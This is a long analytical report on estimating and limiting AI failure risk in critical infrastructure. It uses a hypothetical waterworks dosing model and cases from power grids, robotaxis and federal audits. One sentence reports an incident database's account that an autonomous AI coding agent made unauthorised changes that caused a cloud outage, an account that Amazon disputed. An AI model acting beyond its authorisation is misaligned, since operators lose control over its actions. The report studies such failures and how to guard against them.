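An estimate based only on test results ignores what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian methods include that knowledge, but they normally require the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on those guesses. Conservative Bayesian methods require the assessor to state only one belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below our design goal". The calculation then uses the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with that belief.

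For a failure-free test the mathematics is short. Let ε be the design goal, p the rate the works wants to rule out, and θ the initial confidence that the system meets the goal. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε if the system meets the goal and just above p if it does not. After n clean hours, the odds in favour of the goal have grown by a factor of e^((p−ε)n). Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, so the works needs:

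n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

With a goal of 1 in a million per hour and a required rate of 1 in 100,000, the results are:

| Initial confidence in the goal | Failure-free hours | One works | Forty works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 | 9.5 years | 3 months |
| 50% | 327,000 | 37 years | 11 months |
| 10% | 571,000 | 65 years | 20 months |
| Rule of three | 300,000 | 34 years | 10 months |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. Their method requires 69 million such miles if the initial belief is strong and 476 million if it is weak.

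Forty waterworks could therefore just about finish before the next update, provided that their rivers are similar enough to pool the data and that someone can justify the 90% confidence with more than the vendor's optimism. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by ordinary means. At the waterworks, this would support a claim about the dosing system including its fixed logic, but not about the model alone.

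An update weakens the claim unless engineers are very sure that the new version is no worse. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no more miles. It needs 19 million more if they are 99% sure, and 170 million more if they are 80% sure. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the strong initial belief applied only to the old version.

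The vendor's record of past updates gives some indication of how likely the next one is to be harmless. Littlewood and Strigini, writing about development methods, use a formula in which someone who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in a row should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). At four updates a year, 20 harmless updates would take five years and give a probability of 21/22, or about 95%, that the next is harmless. The works should therefore still expect a harmful update every five or six years. Even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that each update is much like the last.

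Changes of season are a little easier to handle, but only when the new season is likely to be no more dangerous than the old one. In the example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios from autumn and winter replaced about 120 new ones in spring and summer, because the researchers could assume with 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. A works cannot make that assumption when it uses its summer records to predict how the model will perform in winter.

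### What incident databases contain

If testing one plant takes too long, an alternative is to count failures everywhere. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, contained 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its editors added 148 more from May to July. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted these 148 into ten groups, the largest being scams (27) and political influence (25). There was no group for power or water. The closest group covered machines and safety systems in the physical world, and at least half of its 18 incidents involved robotaxis.

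One of the 18 cases resembles the failure a waterworks should fear most, in which the system underestimates a danger. Google's earthquake alert system reportedly underestimated the Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey in February 2023, and millions of people did not receive an urgent warning. The database's editors added the case more than three years later. Atherton warns that such additions partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, a search of Kosovo's local news produced a large cluster of incidents there.

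The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes infrastructure. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) describes hackers who used commercial language models to break into the office systems of Monterrey's water utility and then tried to reach its operational technology. The OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) covers attacks on Siemens industrial controllers. In both cases the attackers used AI, so neither is evidence of how often a utility's own AI fails.

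The cause of an incident can be in dispute. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) attributes a 13-hour disruption of a cloud service to unauthorised changes by an AI agent, while Amazon blamed user error. Anyone counting AI failures would have to decide which account to accept.

Many incidents never reach a database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that reliance on the media skews databases towards large companies in English-speaking countries, and *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) attributes under-reporting in critical infrastructure to voluntary participation. A mid-sized waterworks that corrected a wrong chemical dose before anyone fell ill would have little reason to publicise the error.

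That near miss would be valuable evidence, because near misses are much more common than disasters. Yet in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI. The EU's AI Act sets a two-day deadline for reporting infrastructure disruption, but only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible". Sidhu and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. A faulty update that affected forty waterworks could therefore be counted as one incident or forty.

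The missing exposure data are an equally serious problem. Suppose a database lists four failures of dosing models in a year. If 5,000 plants use such models and half of all failures become public, the rate is 0.0016 failures per plant per year. If 100 plants use them and only 1% of failures become public, the rate is 4. These estimates differ by a factor of 2,500, too much to help a plant decide whether to buy a second analyser. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident narratives to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

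A survey can give a better estimate than news stories because it also counts organisations that had no incident. In the *2025 Q4 Incident Report Summary* (2026) from WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing centre, 8% of respondents reported at least one cybersecurity incident that quarter. At that rate, the annual figure could be anywhere from 8%, if the same organisations were affected every quarter, to 32%, if different ones were. This range is usable, but it covers ordinary cybersecurity incidents and depends on who responded. A similar survey about AI failures would be more useful to a waterworks than many more news stories.

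### Expert estimates and risk matrices

When records are missing, managers ask experts to estimate the likelihood of failure. Experts are well calibrated if events they rate at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Most people are overconfident without training. In a classic experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, volunteers gave ranges for general-knowledge quantities and were supposed to be 98% sure of each. The true value fell outside the range for 426 of 1,000 answers, compared with about 20 if the volunteers had been well calibrated. The volunteers were not safety engineers, but nuclear experts also underestimated the frequency of core damage before the first large calculation of it in 1975.

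Specialists can also disagree about what the same evidence means. The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends stricter development practices for more critical software. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that the standard's users still disagreed about what reliability they could claim after following these practices. Two honest assessors could therefore estimate quite different failure rates from the same file on the dosing system.

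Structured elicitation tries to reduce both problems. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts also answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight. The waterworks could ask five people separately to give a range for how many times the ammonia probe needed cleaning last year, then compare the ranges with the maintenance log. This should improve estimates about probes and alarms, where staff have years of feedback. It is less promising for the next version of the model, because someone who knows the probe well may be no better than others at predicting what retraining will change.

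Organisations often turn such estimates into a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and harm on the other. In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Suppose the waterworks uses a simple one that divides likelihood at 10% a year and harm at 100 people made ill:

| Risk | Chance per year | People made ill | Cell | Rating | Expected illnesses per year |
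|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 110 | High likelihood, high harm | High | 13 |
| B | 9% | 1,000 | Low likelihood, high harm | Medium | 90 |

The manager would deal with A first, although B is expected to make nearly seven times as many people ill. A is just above both thresholds, while B is just below one and far above the other. More cells would reduce the error but not remove it. Cox also showed that if the more likely risks tend to be less harmful, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Infrastructure often has that pattern, with many small faults and a few rare disasters. Writing the estimated ranges next to each risk avoids the problem and takes hardly any more work.

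### Attackers who change their plans

An intruder may respond to each new safeguard, unlike an accidental fault such as a film growing on the ammonia probe. Suppose an intruder who wants to alter the dose can either send a false update, with a 30% chance of success, or steal a staff password, with a 20% chance. All past attacks used false updates because they were more likely to succeed. If the works blocks false updates, a calculation based on past attacks would put the remaining risk at zero. But the intruder would switch to stealing passwords, so the chance of success would fall only to 20%.

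Attackers' abilities change too. The hackers in Monterrey used AI for reconnaissance and to write malicious scripts, so attack rates on water utilities from before such tools existed are a poor guide to the next few years. Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity*, accept that attackers change faster than historical baselines and propose a score instead of a probability. Exposed systems and an attractive target raise the score, while good logs and prompt updates lower it. A water utility could use the score to see whether it is becoming easier to attack, but could not multiply it by the cost of an attack to get an expected loss.

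Probabilities are useful for some narrower predictions about attackers. Corona-Fraga and colleagues describe the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published software vulnerability within 30 days. Its developers can check their predictions because there are many vulnerabilities and each outcome is known within a month. An estimate of the chance that a particular group will attack one waterworks this year can't be checked this way.

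### Numbers a waterworks could use

The most reliable estimates come from simple equipment that stays the same and that staff can test often, such as the outlet valve in the redesigned dosing system. By the rule of three, 300 test closures without a failure show with 95% confidence that the valve fails less than once in 100 attempts. If all forty works have the same valve and test it weekly, they will have 300 results in eight weeks. Those results will still apply after the vendor's next update, although wear might eventually make them obsolete.

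| Quantity | Possible evidence | Good enough to use? |
|---|---|---|
| Valve fails to close | 300 tests, no failures: below 1% | Yes, with regular maintenance |
| Ammonia probe is fouled | 4 of 104 weekly checks: about 1% to 10% of weeks | Yes, as a range |
| Staff miss an alarm | 3 of 30 surprise drills: about 2% to 27% | Yes, for rough comparisons |
| Current model errs in ordinary water | Pooled records from similar works | Yes, until the next update |
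| Current model errs in rare conditions | A few cold spells | Only as a loose upper bound |
| Next version is worse | History of past updates | Only as a rough guess |
| A skilled attacker targets the works | Few comparable cases | No |

If the works cannot estimate how often the model will fail, it can assume a deliberately pessimistic figure, such as one dangerous episode after every quarterly update, and multiply it by the valve's measured failure rate. Four episodes a year and a valve that fails once in 100 attempts give 0.04 harmful events a year, or one in 25 years. If that is too many, the manager knows that the works needs another barrier. The calculation is valid only if the valve and its analyser do not share a weakness with the model.

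## What protects against failures that nobody listed?

The outlet valve can stop under-chlorinated water whatever the cause, but only because engineers anticipated that the water might be under-chlorinated. If they anticipate neither the cause of a failure nor its effect, the plant may have no safeguard against it. The evidence on this comes from cars, power grids and laboratory tests, not from waterworks.

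### Known and unknown scenarios

Carmakers have a standard for this problem. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from driving systems that work as designed but meet a situation they cannot handle, such as a camera facing low sun. The standard calls its subject the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. As *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains, engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For the dosing model, the result might look like this:

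| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Clear summer water, which the model handles well | The ammonia probe drifts and the dose falls |
| **Unknown** | An odd mix of readings for which the dose happens to be right | Ammonia-rich water from a new factory arrives while a film covers the probe |

The aim is to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes how a scenario that engineers discover during validation becomes a known one. They can then test it and change the design. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) notes that the standard's annex offers STPA as one way to find the circumstances that trigger hazardous behaviour.

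Engineers can evaluate known driving scenarios one at a time. For unknown ones, they must use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). This evidence has the same limits as any record of operation without failures. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the manufacturer must also monitor the vehicles after release, including checking how accurate its risk estimate was. A waterworks could do the same cheaply by comparing the number of unlisted failures each year with the number it expected.

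A small group of unknown scenarios can still be dangerous, because its size reflects how many scenarios it contains, not how risky they are. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure the size of the hazardous group. It also applies only to road vehicles, so a waterworks could borrow the idea but would not be bound by the standard.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

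There is a simple way to estimate how often new types of event will turn up. The British codebreakers Alan Turing and Jack Good devised it during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If a log contains n events, and f₁ types appear in it exactly once, then:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

We can see why by treating each event in the log, in turn, as the latest. That event would have been new only if its type appears just once in the log.

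Suppose the waterworks has logged 40 anomalies in two years, and six types appear only once. The chance that the next anomaly is of a new type is about 6/40, or 15%. At 20 anomalies a year, the staff should expect two or three new types next year. Forty events is a small sample, so the true chance could easily be half or double the estimate. The estimate is still a useful check on an engineer's belief that the list of failure modes is complete.

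The estimate doesn't measure severity. The next new type could be a harmless sensor glitch or an outbreak. The estimate also depends on how finely the staff define a type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applied the method to machine learning, using recordings from wearable motion sensors. One dataset contained 14 states when sorted by activity alone, 44 when the tilt of the sensor was added, and 78 when the intensity of movement was added too. With a still finer definition, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. A works that groups its anomalies loosely will get a more reassuring figure, so it should set its categories before counting.

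Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each state by the harm an error in that state could cause. An engineer can do this for an unseen combination of listed conditions, such as cold, cloudy water with high ammonia, but not for a condition that nobody listed.

The estimate also fails when anomalies come in runs. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives an example in which each type repeats several times before another replaces it. If every new type of anomaly occurs two or three times in a row and then hardly ever returns, almost no type appears exactly once. The estimate is then close to zero, although about 40% of events are of a new type. Staff should therefore count three alarms set off by one fouled probe in the same morning as a single event.

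Even a careful log describes only the past. If the works compiled its log before the factory opened, the 15% applies to the river as it was before the factory changed it.

### A storm outside the forecasting data

Power grids have already had a failure of this kind. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought record drops in temperature to much of the United States. Grid operators schedule generators to match demand forecasts from models fitted to past data. PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, told S&P Global (2023) that its model "had never seen the conditions" of 23 December, when extreme cold coincided with a holiday and a weekend. PJM did not name the type of model, but any model that learns from past data shares this weakness.

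According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), demand peaked at 136,010 megawatts, about 9,000 more than forecast. PJM began the day with about 158,000 megawatts of capacity, so the forecasting error alone would have used less than a third of its margin. But the cold also caused generators to trip or fail to start, at a rate of roughly 1,800 megawatts an hour from about two in the afternoon, and PJM had little or no notice of 92% of the failures. PJM had generally assumed that gas producers in the region would lose 2 to 3 billion cubic feet a day, as they typically did in cold weather, but they lost closer to 10 billion.

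PJM used emergency procedures, including a public appeal to save electricity, and kept its customers supplied, while some areas to the south had to cut customers off. PJM had scheduled its reserves for ordinary errors and breakdowns, but spare generation can make up a shortfall whatever the cause. This is the best real-world evidence for assuming that failures will happen and limiting their consequences, though it is only one event, and PJM wrote the account of its own performance.

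The other approaches would have helped to different degrees:

- **Existing frameworks** had little to extend. The consultant Alison Silverstein told S&P Global that there were no industry standards for forecasting in extreme weather. She also objected to judging forecasts by their average error, which hides the rare large misses.
- **Hazard analysis** would probably have exposed PJM's reliance on what generator owners told it about their equipment, because STPA asks what happens when a controller receives wrong information.
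- **A probability calculation** would have been too optimistic if it treated high demand and generator failures as independent, since the same cold caused both.
- **Testers** could have fed the model temperatures colder than any on record. They would have had no correct answer for comparison, but they could have seen whether predicted demand kept rising.

### Second models and shared errors

Using forecasting software from different suppliers was little help during Elliott, when nobody had enough data on such cold weather. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, used systems from two suppliers as well as its own, but its forecast error was 9%. That was larger than the error in Texas (8%), PJM (about 7% too low) or the Midwest (5.5%). Grid operators usually aim for no more than 3%. New England forecast its peak accurately, probably because its temperatures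 were closer to normal and fewer of its homes use electric heating.

Texas's grid operator had a separate problem with its backup forecasting system. On 6 December it had installed an upgrade to its main system, and the new forecasts counted the effect of holidays twice. Staff noticed before the storm and switched to a backup from another supplier, which could use only one provider's weather forecasts. One of the operator's own forecasters concluded that the backup did worse than the main system would have done. The main system's supplier denied that its software was at fault and said that the operator had not had time to test the upgrade. Whoever was at fault, an update shortly before unusual weather left staff with a weaker model, and the waterworks takes the same risk with each quarterly update.

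The pandemic provided a similar test. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (2023) trained three types of neural network on electricity demand data up to 2018 and compared their forecasts for 2020. Most were less accurate than before, and two had especially large errors during the spring lockdown. The third had smaller errors, possibly because it had fitted normal demand less closely. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model often failed together.

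A waterworks would therefore gain little from adding a second learned model with the same inputs and a similar training history. The redesigned system's cautious fixed formula is a better choice because, although it will also make errors about ammonia, it doesn't use the ammonia probe, so a film on the probe won't cause them.

### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can watch for conditions that the model does not know and hand control to the fallback. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types, which they apply to software that finds a runway during landing:

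| What the monitor checks | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions that engineers have specified | Is the water between 1°C and 25°C? |
| Similarity to the training data | Has the model seen this combination of readings before? |
| The model's own reliability | Do its internal signals suggest an error? |

The second type is popular with researchers, but Dario and colleagues point out that unfamiliarity only roughly predicts error, because a model can handle a new situation correctly and fail in a familiar one.

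Realistic tests have produced mixed results. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested monitors for classifiers that screen text for harmful content. The monitors detected 86.8% of the shifts in the input text that the researchers created, after an average of about 40 inputs. Most of these were large shifts, from harmless text to mostly harmful text, and the test did not measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate. On varied production traffic, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless someone recalibrated the monitors.

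Text is very different from river readings, but the same figures would be a problem for the waterworks. If the monitor received a set of readings every five minutes, a delay of 40 inputs would last more than three hours, while under-dosed water would reach the outlet after one hour. If the monitor gave a false alarm on one check in a thousand, staff would get about two false alarms a week. At 5.4 times that rate, they would get about 11 a week and would probably start to ignore the alarms.

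Some monitors are faster. On satellite images, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that methods that check one input at a time usually took milliseconds or less but were somewhat less accurate. Methods that wait for a batch of data were effective but slower. A works could run both kinds, using the fast one to trigger a laboratory sample and the slow one to trigger a switch in control.

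Buyers should also ask how a vendor tested its monitor. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a new warning signal showed no added benefit in a strict test. The apparent gain in an easier pilot was about ten times that in the main test. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies a robot control model, recommends measuring false alarms, misses and the usable time between warning and failure. It also notes that aborting an action does not diagnose the problem or finish the task.

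### Handing control to people

People can recognise a situation that no model has seen, which is one reason for the manual fallback that CISA recommends. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) reports that errors in electricity demand forecasts reached about 5% in the first weeks of the lockdown, and that experts intervened to correct the models. Such corrections did not always restore normal accuracy. According to *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), California's grid operator overestimated demand by 5.39% in April 2020 even after manual adjustments, compared with 1.28% a year earlier. Over the same period, Germany's error shrank from a 3.51% underestimate to a 2.49% overestimate.

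Those experts knew that something was wrong because everyone had heard of the pandemic, but control-room staff may have no such clue. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a computer recommends and to overlook problems it doesn't flag. In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues gave volunteers a mostly reliable computer aid in a simulated flight task. The volunteers missed events that the aid didn't flag, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments contradicted it. Waterworks staff who trusted the model could make the same mistakes, and might also be out of practice at dosing by hand.

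Takeover can also fail when too many machines need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis were programmed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and, when uncertain, to request confirmation from a remote assistant. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

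Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. their requests began to far exceed the usual number. Cars waited at junctions for an answer, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

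SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that at least 63 cars needed manual retrieval. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

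Such a system can fail quickly when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 remote operators each answer one request a minute. If cars send 15 requests a minute, they hardly wait. If they send 25, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request waits 15 minutes for an answer. Waymo declined to tell the city its actual ratio of remote operators to cars.

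The safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, because Waymo had listed dark traffic lights as a risk, but apparently not hundreds of cars sending queries about them at once.

With hindsight, several approaches could have found the problem. Analysts using STPA ask what happens if a command arrives late, and a remote assistant's confirmation is a command. Testers could have flooded the assistance line with simulated requests. A calculation that treated each car's request as independent would have missed the surge. Governance rules that only required a person in the loop would have been met without preventing the problem, because the people in the loop were the bottleneck. An operator that expected failures would have set a limit on waiting time and suspended the service when cars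 exceeded it. Koopman also thought that Waymo should have stopped earlier.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark blackout areas for its cars. Both changes address a failure that is now known. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the 4 July 2026 celebrations, and the mayor asked for state standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, California ordered the company to stop driving on freeways after its cars had trouble with construction zones, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports.

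The vendor of the dosing model could face a similar surge. If a faulty update reached forty waterworks on the same night, all forty might call a support line with two engineers on duty.

### The five approaches compared

| Approach | What it does about unlisted failures | What it still assumes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending frameworks | Requires monitoring, incident plans and a return to conventional control | Staff notice the problem, and enough of them can take over | Experts corrected forecasts in 2020; Waymo's assistants could not keep up |
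| Hazard analysis | Guards against unsafe states and commands, so a safeguard can cover causes nobody named | The team has identified the right states and drawn all the important connections | Case studies, mostly by supporters |
| Calculating probability | Estimates how often new types of event will appear | The future resembles the log, and events do not come in runs | Sound mathematics under those conditions, but no guide to severity |
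| Testing by attack | Searches for weaknesses whatever might trigger them | The copy behaves like the plant, and testers try the right kind of disturbance | Targeted tests found weaknesses that random faults missed; detectors often missed new families of attack |
| Assuming failure | Keeps reserves, limits and fallbacks that work whatever the cause | The operator protects the right service and has enough in reserve | PJM's reserves in 2022; few controlled tests |

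Hazard analysis and assuming that failures will happen both protect against the effects of failures, so they depend less on a complete list of causes. But no trial has tested either approach by comparing how well different plants coped with an unlisted failure that researchers had kept secret.

### The unlisted failure at the waterworks

In the dosing example, a factory discharges warm, ammonia-rich water for two weeks while a film keeps the ammonia reading low. The model proposes too little chlorine, but the dose stays within the permitted range.

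Engineers who extended existing frameworks might have listed the river's users before the factory opened. Requiring a person to approve sharp changes in dose would not help, because the false reading keeps the dose fairly steady. The monthly laboratory check of the probe has only about an even chance of falling within the two weeks. A monitor for unfamiliar data could miss the event, since warm water with a low ammonia reading may look like data from an ordinary summer day.

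A team that used STPA would already have asked what happens when the model receives wrong information, even if it didn't know about the factory. Its separate program would compare the doses with the analyser's readings and raise the alarm, provided the analyser was right. But some analysers measure total chlorine, which includes chlorine that has already reacted with ammonia and become a weaker disinfectant. The reading could then look normal while the water was unsafe.

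The probability calculation omits the new discharge and uses figures for the ammonia probe from before the factory opened, so its estimate of the risk is wrong. It would still have led the engineers to separate the alarm limit from the probe, and that change remains useful.

If testers halved the ammonia readings in old records, they would see the dose fall and the fixed logic accept it. They would find this weakness while looking for an intruder, but the remedy would also work against a film. Old records could not show how the analyser responds to ammonia-rich water. Somebody would have to mix a sample and measure it, which is inexpensive but easy to overlook.

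In the system redesigned to assume failure, a second instrument measures chlorine in a different way. If it measures only the chlorine that has not reacted, it will read low and can close the outlet valve. But if the valve closes only when two of three instruments read low, and two of them measure total chlorine, the valve will stay open even though the third instrument's low reading is correct.

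Once the valve closes, the town has 12 hours of stored water, but the discharge lasts two weeks. The simple controller may not solve the problem, because its fixed dose might also be too low for this much ammonia. Staff would have to take samples, discover the ammonia and set a higher dose by hand, or find another source of water. The manager could test this by giving the staff on one shift a sample with an unexplained fault and measuring how long they take to identify it and work out a safe dose.

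## Are the frameworks carried out, and do they reduce incidents?

The measures in a framework, such as a drill in which staff face an unexplained fault, protect customers only if the operator carries them out and acts on what it learns. An operator can do the easy parts of an assessment and skip the rest, or complete the assessment and then install the vendor's next update regardless of the findings. A waterworks can also refuse the update and still have as many unsafe chemical doses as before. So evidence that operators carry out a framework does not show that it changes their decisions, and evidence of changed decisions does not show that fewer people are harmed.

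Auditors and researchers have looked at all three matters, but the studies that counted incidents were about ordinary cybersecurity.

### Seventeen federal assessments

In October 2023, a US executive order gave federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in the infrastructure sectors they oversee. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for a subsector. GAO then checked them against six activities that it had taken from federal guidance and reviewed with experts inside and outside the organisation. GAO counted how many assessments covered each activity:

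| Activity | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks, including their likelihood | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Rate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify safeguards | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match safeguards to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The agencies received full marks 48 of a possible 51 times for describing methods, uses and safeguards. They received no full marks for the other three activities, which help a reader decide what to deal with first. Only one assessment gave any likelihoods, and none combined likelihood with the size of the harm.

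GAO thinks the missing ratings help explain why the agencies did not match safeguards to risks. One assessment mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable without naming them. Such an assessment would not help the waterworks manager choose between a second analyser and an outside review of the model.

The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data on how their sectors use AI and what goes wrong. CISA officials warned that the shortage of historical data might continue. The DHS template also did not ask for likelihoods, levels of risk or how safeguards matched risks, and most agencies said they had followed it. That makes the results less damning than they look. It also suggests that a template's wording matters a great deal, because busy people answer the questions they are given. A better template could still produce unreliable estimates, since the likelihood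 of an AI failure is hard to judge even for a single plant.

CISA issued a new template in August 2024 that closed most of the gaps and allowed for percentages or rankings. GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk, and recommended that DHS fix this quickly. DHS agreed and expected to finish by 31 March 2025, but the recommendation was still open in February 2026 and the estimated completion date had moved to 31 March 2027. According to GAO, DHS attributed the delay to a wider federal review of infrastructure policy, during which the government paused the programme that includes the new guidance.

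The audit is limited because GAO judged documents that federal agencies wrote about whole sectors, not what operators do at their plants. A well-run utility might do much better than its federal agency did in 90 days. GAO also withheld the sectors' names because the information could be sensitive, so a waterworks cannot find out how GAO judged its own sector's assessment.

### From paperwork to decisions

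Whether an assessment changes anything may depend on who does it. To explore this in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) had the language model GPT-5.5 play four roles at a lending company: a top executive, an executive in charge of one business line, a middle manager and the person responsible for the AI system. They gave it NIST's AI framework and a problem to solve.

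Half the scenarios involved a predictive model that scores loan risk, and the other half involved a language-model assistant for the staff who decide on loans. Each scenario presented one of three problems: a refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, or staff who had come to rely too much on the system. Five runs of each combination produced 4 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 120 responses, which a language model scored.

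All 120 responses received full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable tasks and working out who was responsible for what. Only 57 had what the researchers call governance value, meaning the work would help the company notice, decide or correct something. Of those 57, 22 also described a convincing way to reduce the risk.

| Role | Responses with governance value, out of 30 |
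|---|---|
| Top executive | 30 |
| Business-line executive | 18 |
| Middle manager | 6 |
| Person responsible for the system | 3 |

Simons and Broniatowski attribute the pattern to a lack of authority, since the people closest to a system often see a problem first but cannot stop the system or pay for a repair. This is another reason for the waterworks to give someone on each shift the authority to switch off the model.

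Responses about the predictive model also earned full marks for risk reduction more often (17 of 60) than those about the assistant (5 of 60). None of the 20 responses about over-reliance on the assistant earned full marks. The dosing model is more like the predictive model, because engineers can measure its errors and set thresholds for them. That would be harder to do for a language model that summarises maintenance records.

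This is weak evidence about real organisations because no people took part and the test covered lending, not infrastructure. The scorer also looked for a connection to someone with the authority to act, which gave the executives an advantage by definition. Simons and Broniatowski say they did not set out to predict how real staff would behave, and they want to repeat the test with people.

Studies of practitioners show that companies are doing more work on responsible AI, but there is little evidence about the results. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In the earlier studies, individual enthusiasts did much of the work of checking models for bias or explaining their outputs, and they often improvised. Studies since 2023 describe specialised jobs, regular tests and documentation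 that counts towards some employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

In the same practitioners' accounts, many people lacked training or support from their managers, and some feared that documentation would become an exercise in compliance. A few studies of regulated fields such as finance and healthcare found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. An operator could likewise adopt a framework's requirement for "testing and monitoring" without assigning anyone qualified to carry it out.

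Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and only two used controlled experiments. The review can therefore show what practitioners say they do, but not whether it prevents harm. Much of the research is also about fairness, transparency and privacy rather than the safety of physical infrastructure.

A framework may miss some AI use altogether. If an engineer at the waterworks pastes maintenance records into a public chatbot, the tool will not appear in the inventory, and nobody will assess it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports interviews with executives and managers in critical infrastructure about staff who use AI tools without approval. The researchers chose interviews because they believe logs, surveys and incident data cannot reveal enough about the practice. But executives may know little about it, which limits what interviews with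 them can reveal.

No power, water or transport operator seems to have published results from piloting an AI risk framework. The closest examples are pilots of hazard analysis on ordinary digital equipment, such as the HAZCADS pilots at US nuclear plants in 2019.

Research on ordinary cybersecurity gives some idea of what a pilot might find. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021), in *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, asked 30 security practitioners about 20 safeguards from a widely used standard. Each safeguard was rated effective by a majority, but practitioners showed a weak tendency to give higher ratings to safeguards they thought organisations used less often. For example, 26 practitioners rated incident response effective and none rated it ineffective, but 15 thought organisations rarely or almost never had it in place, and only seven thought they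 often or almost always did.

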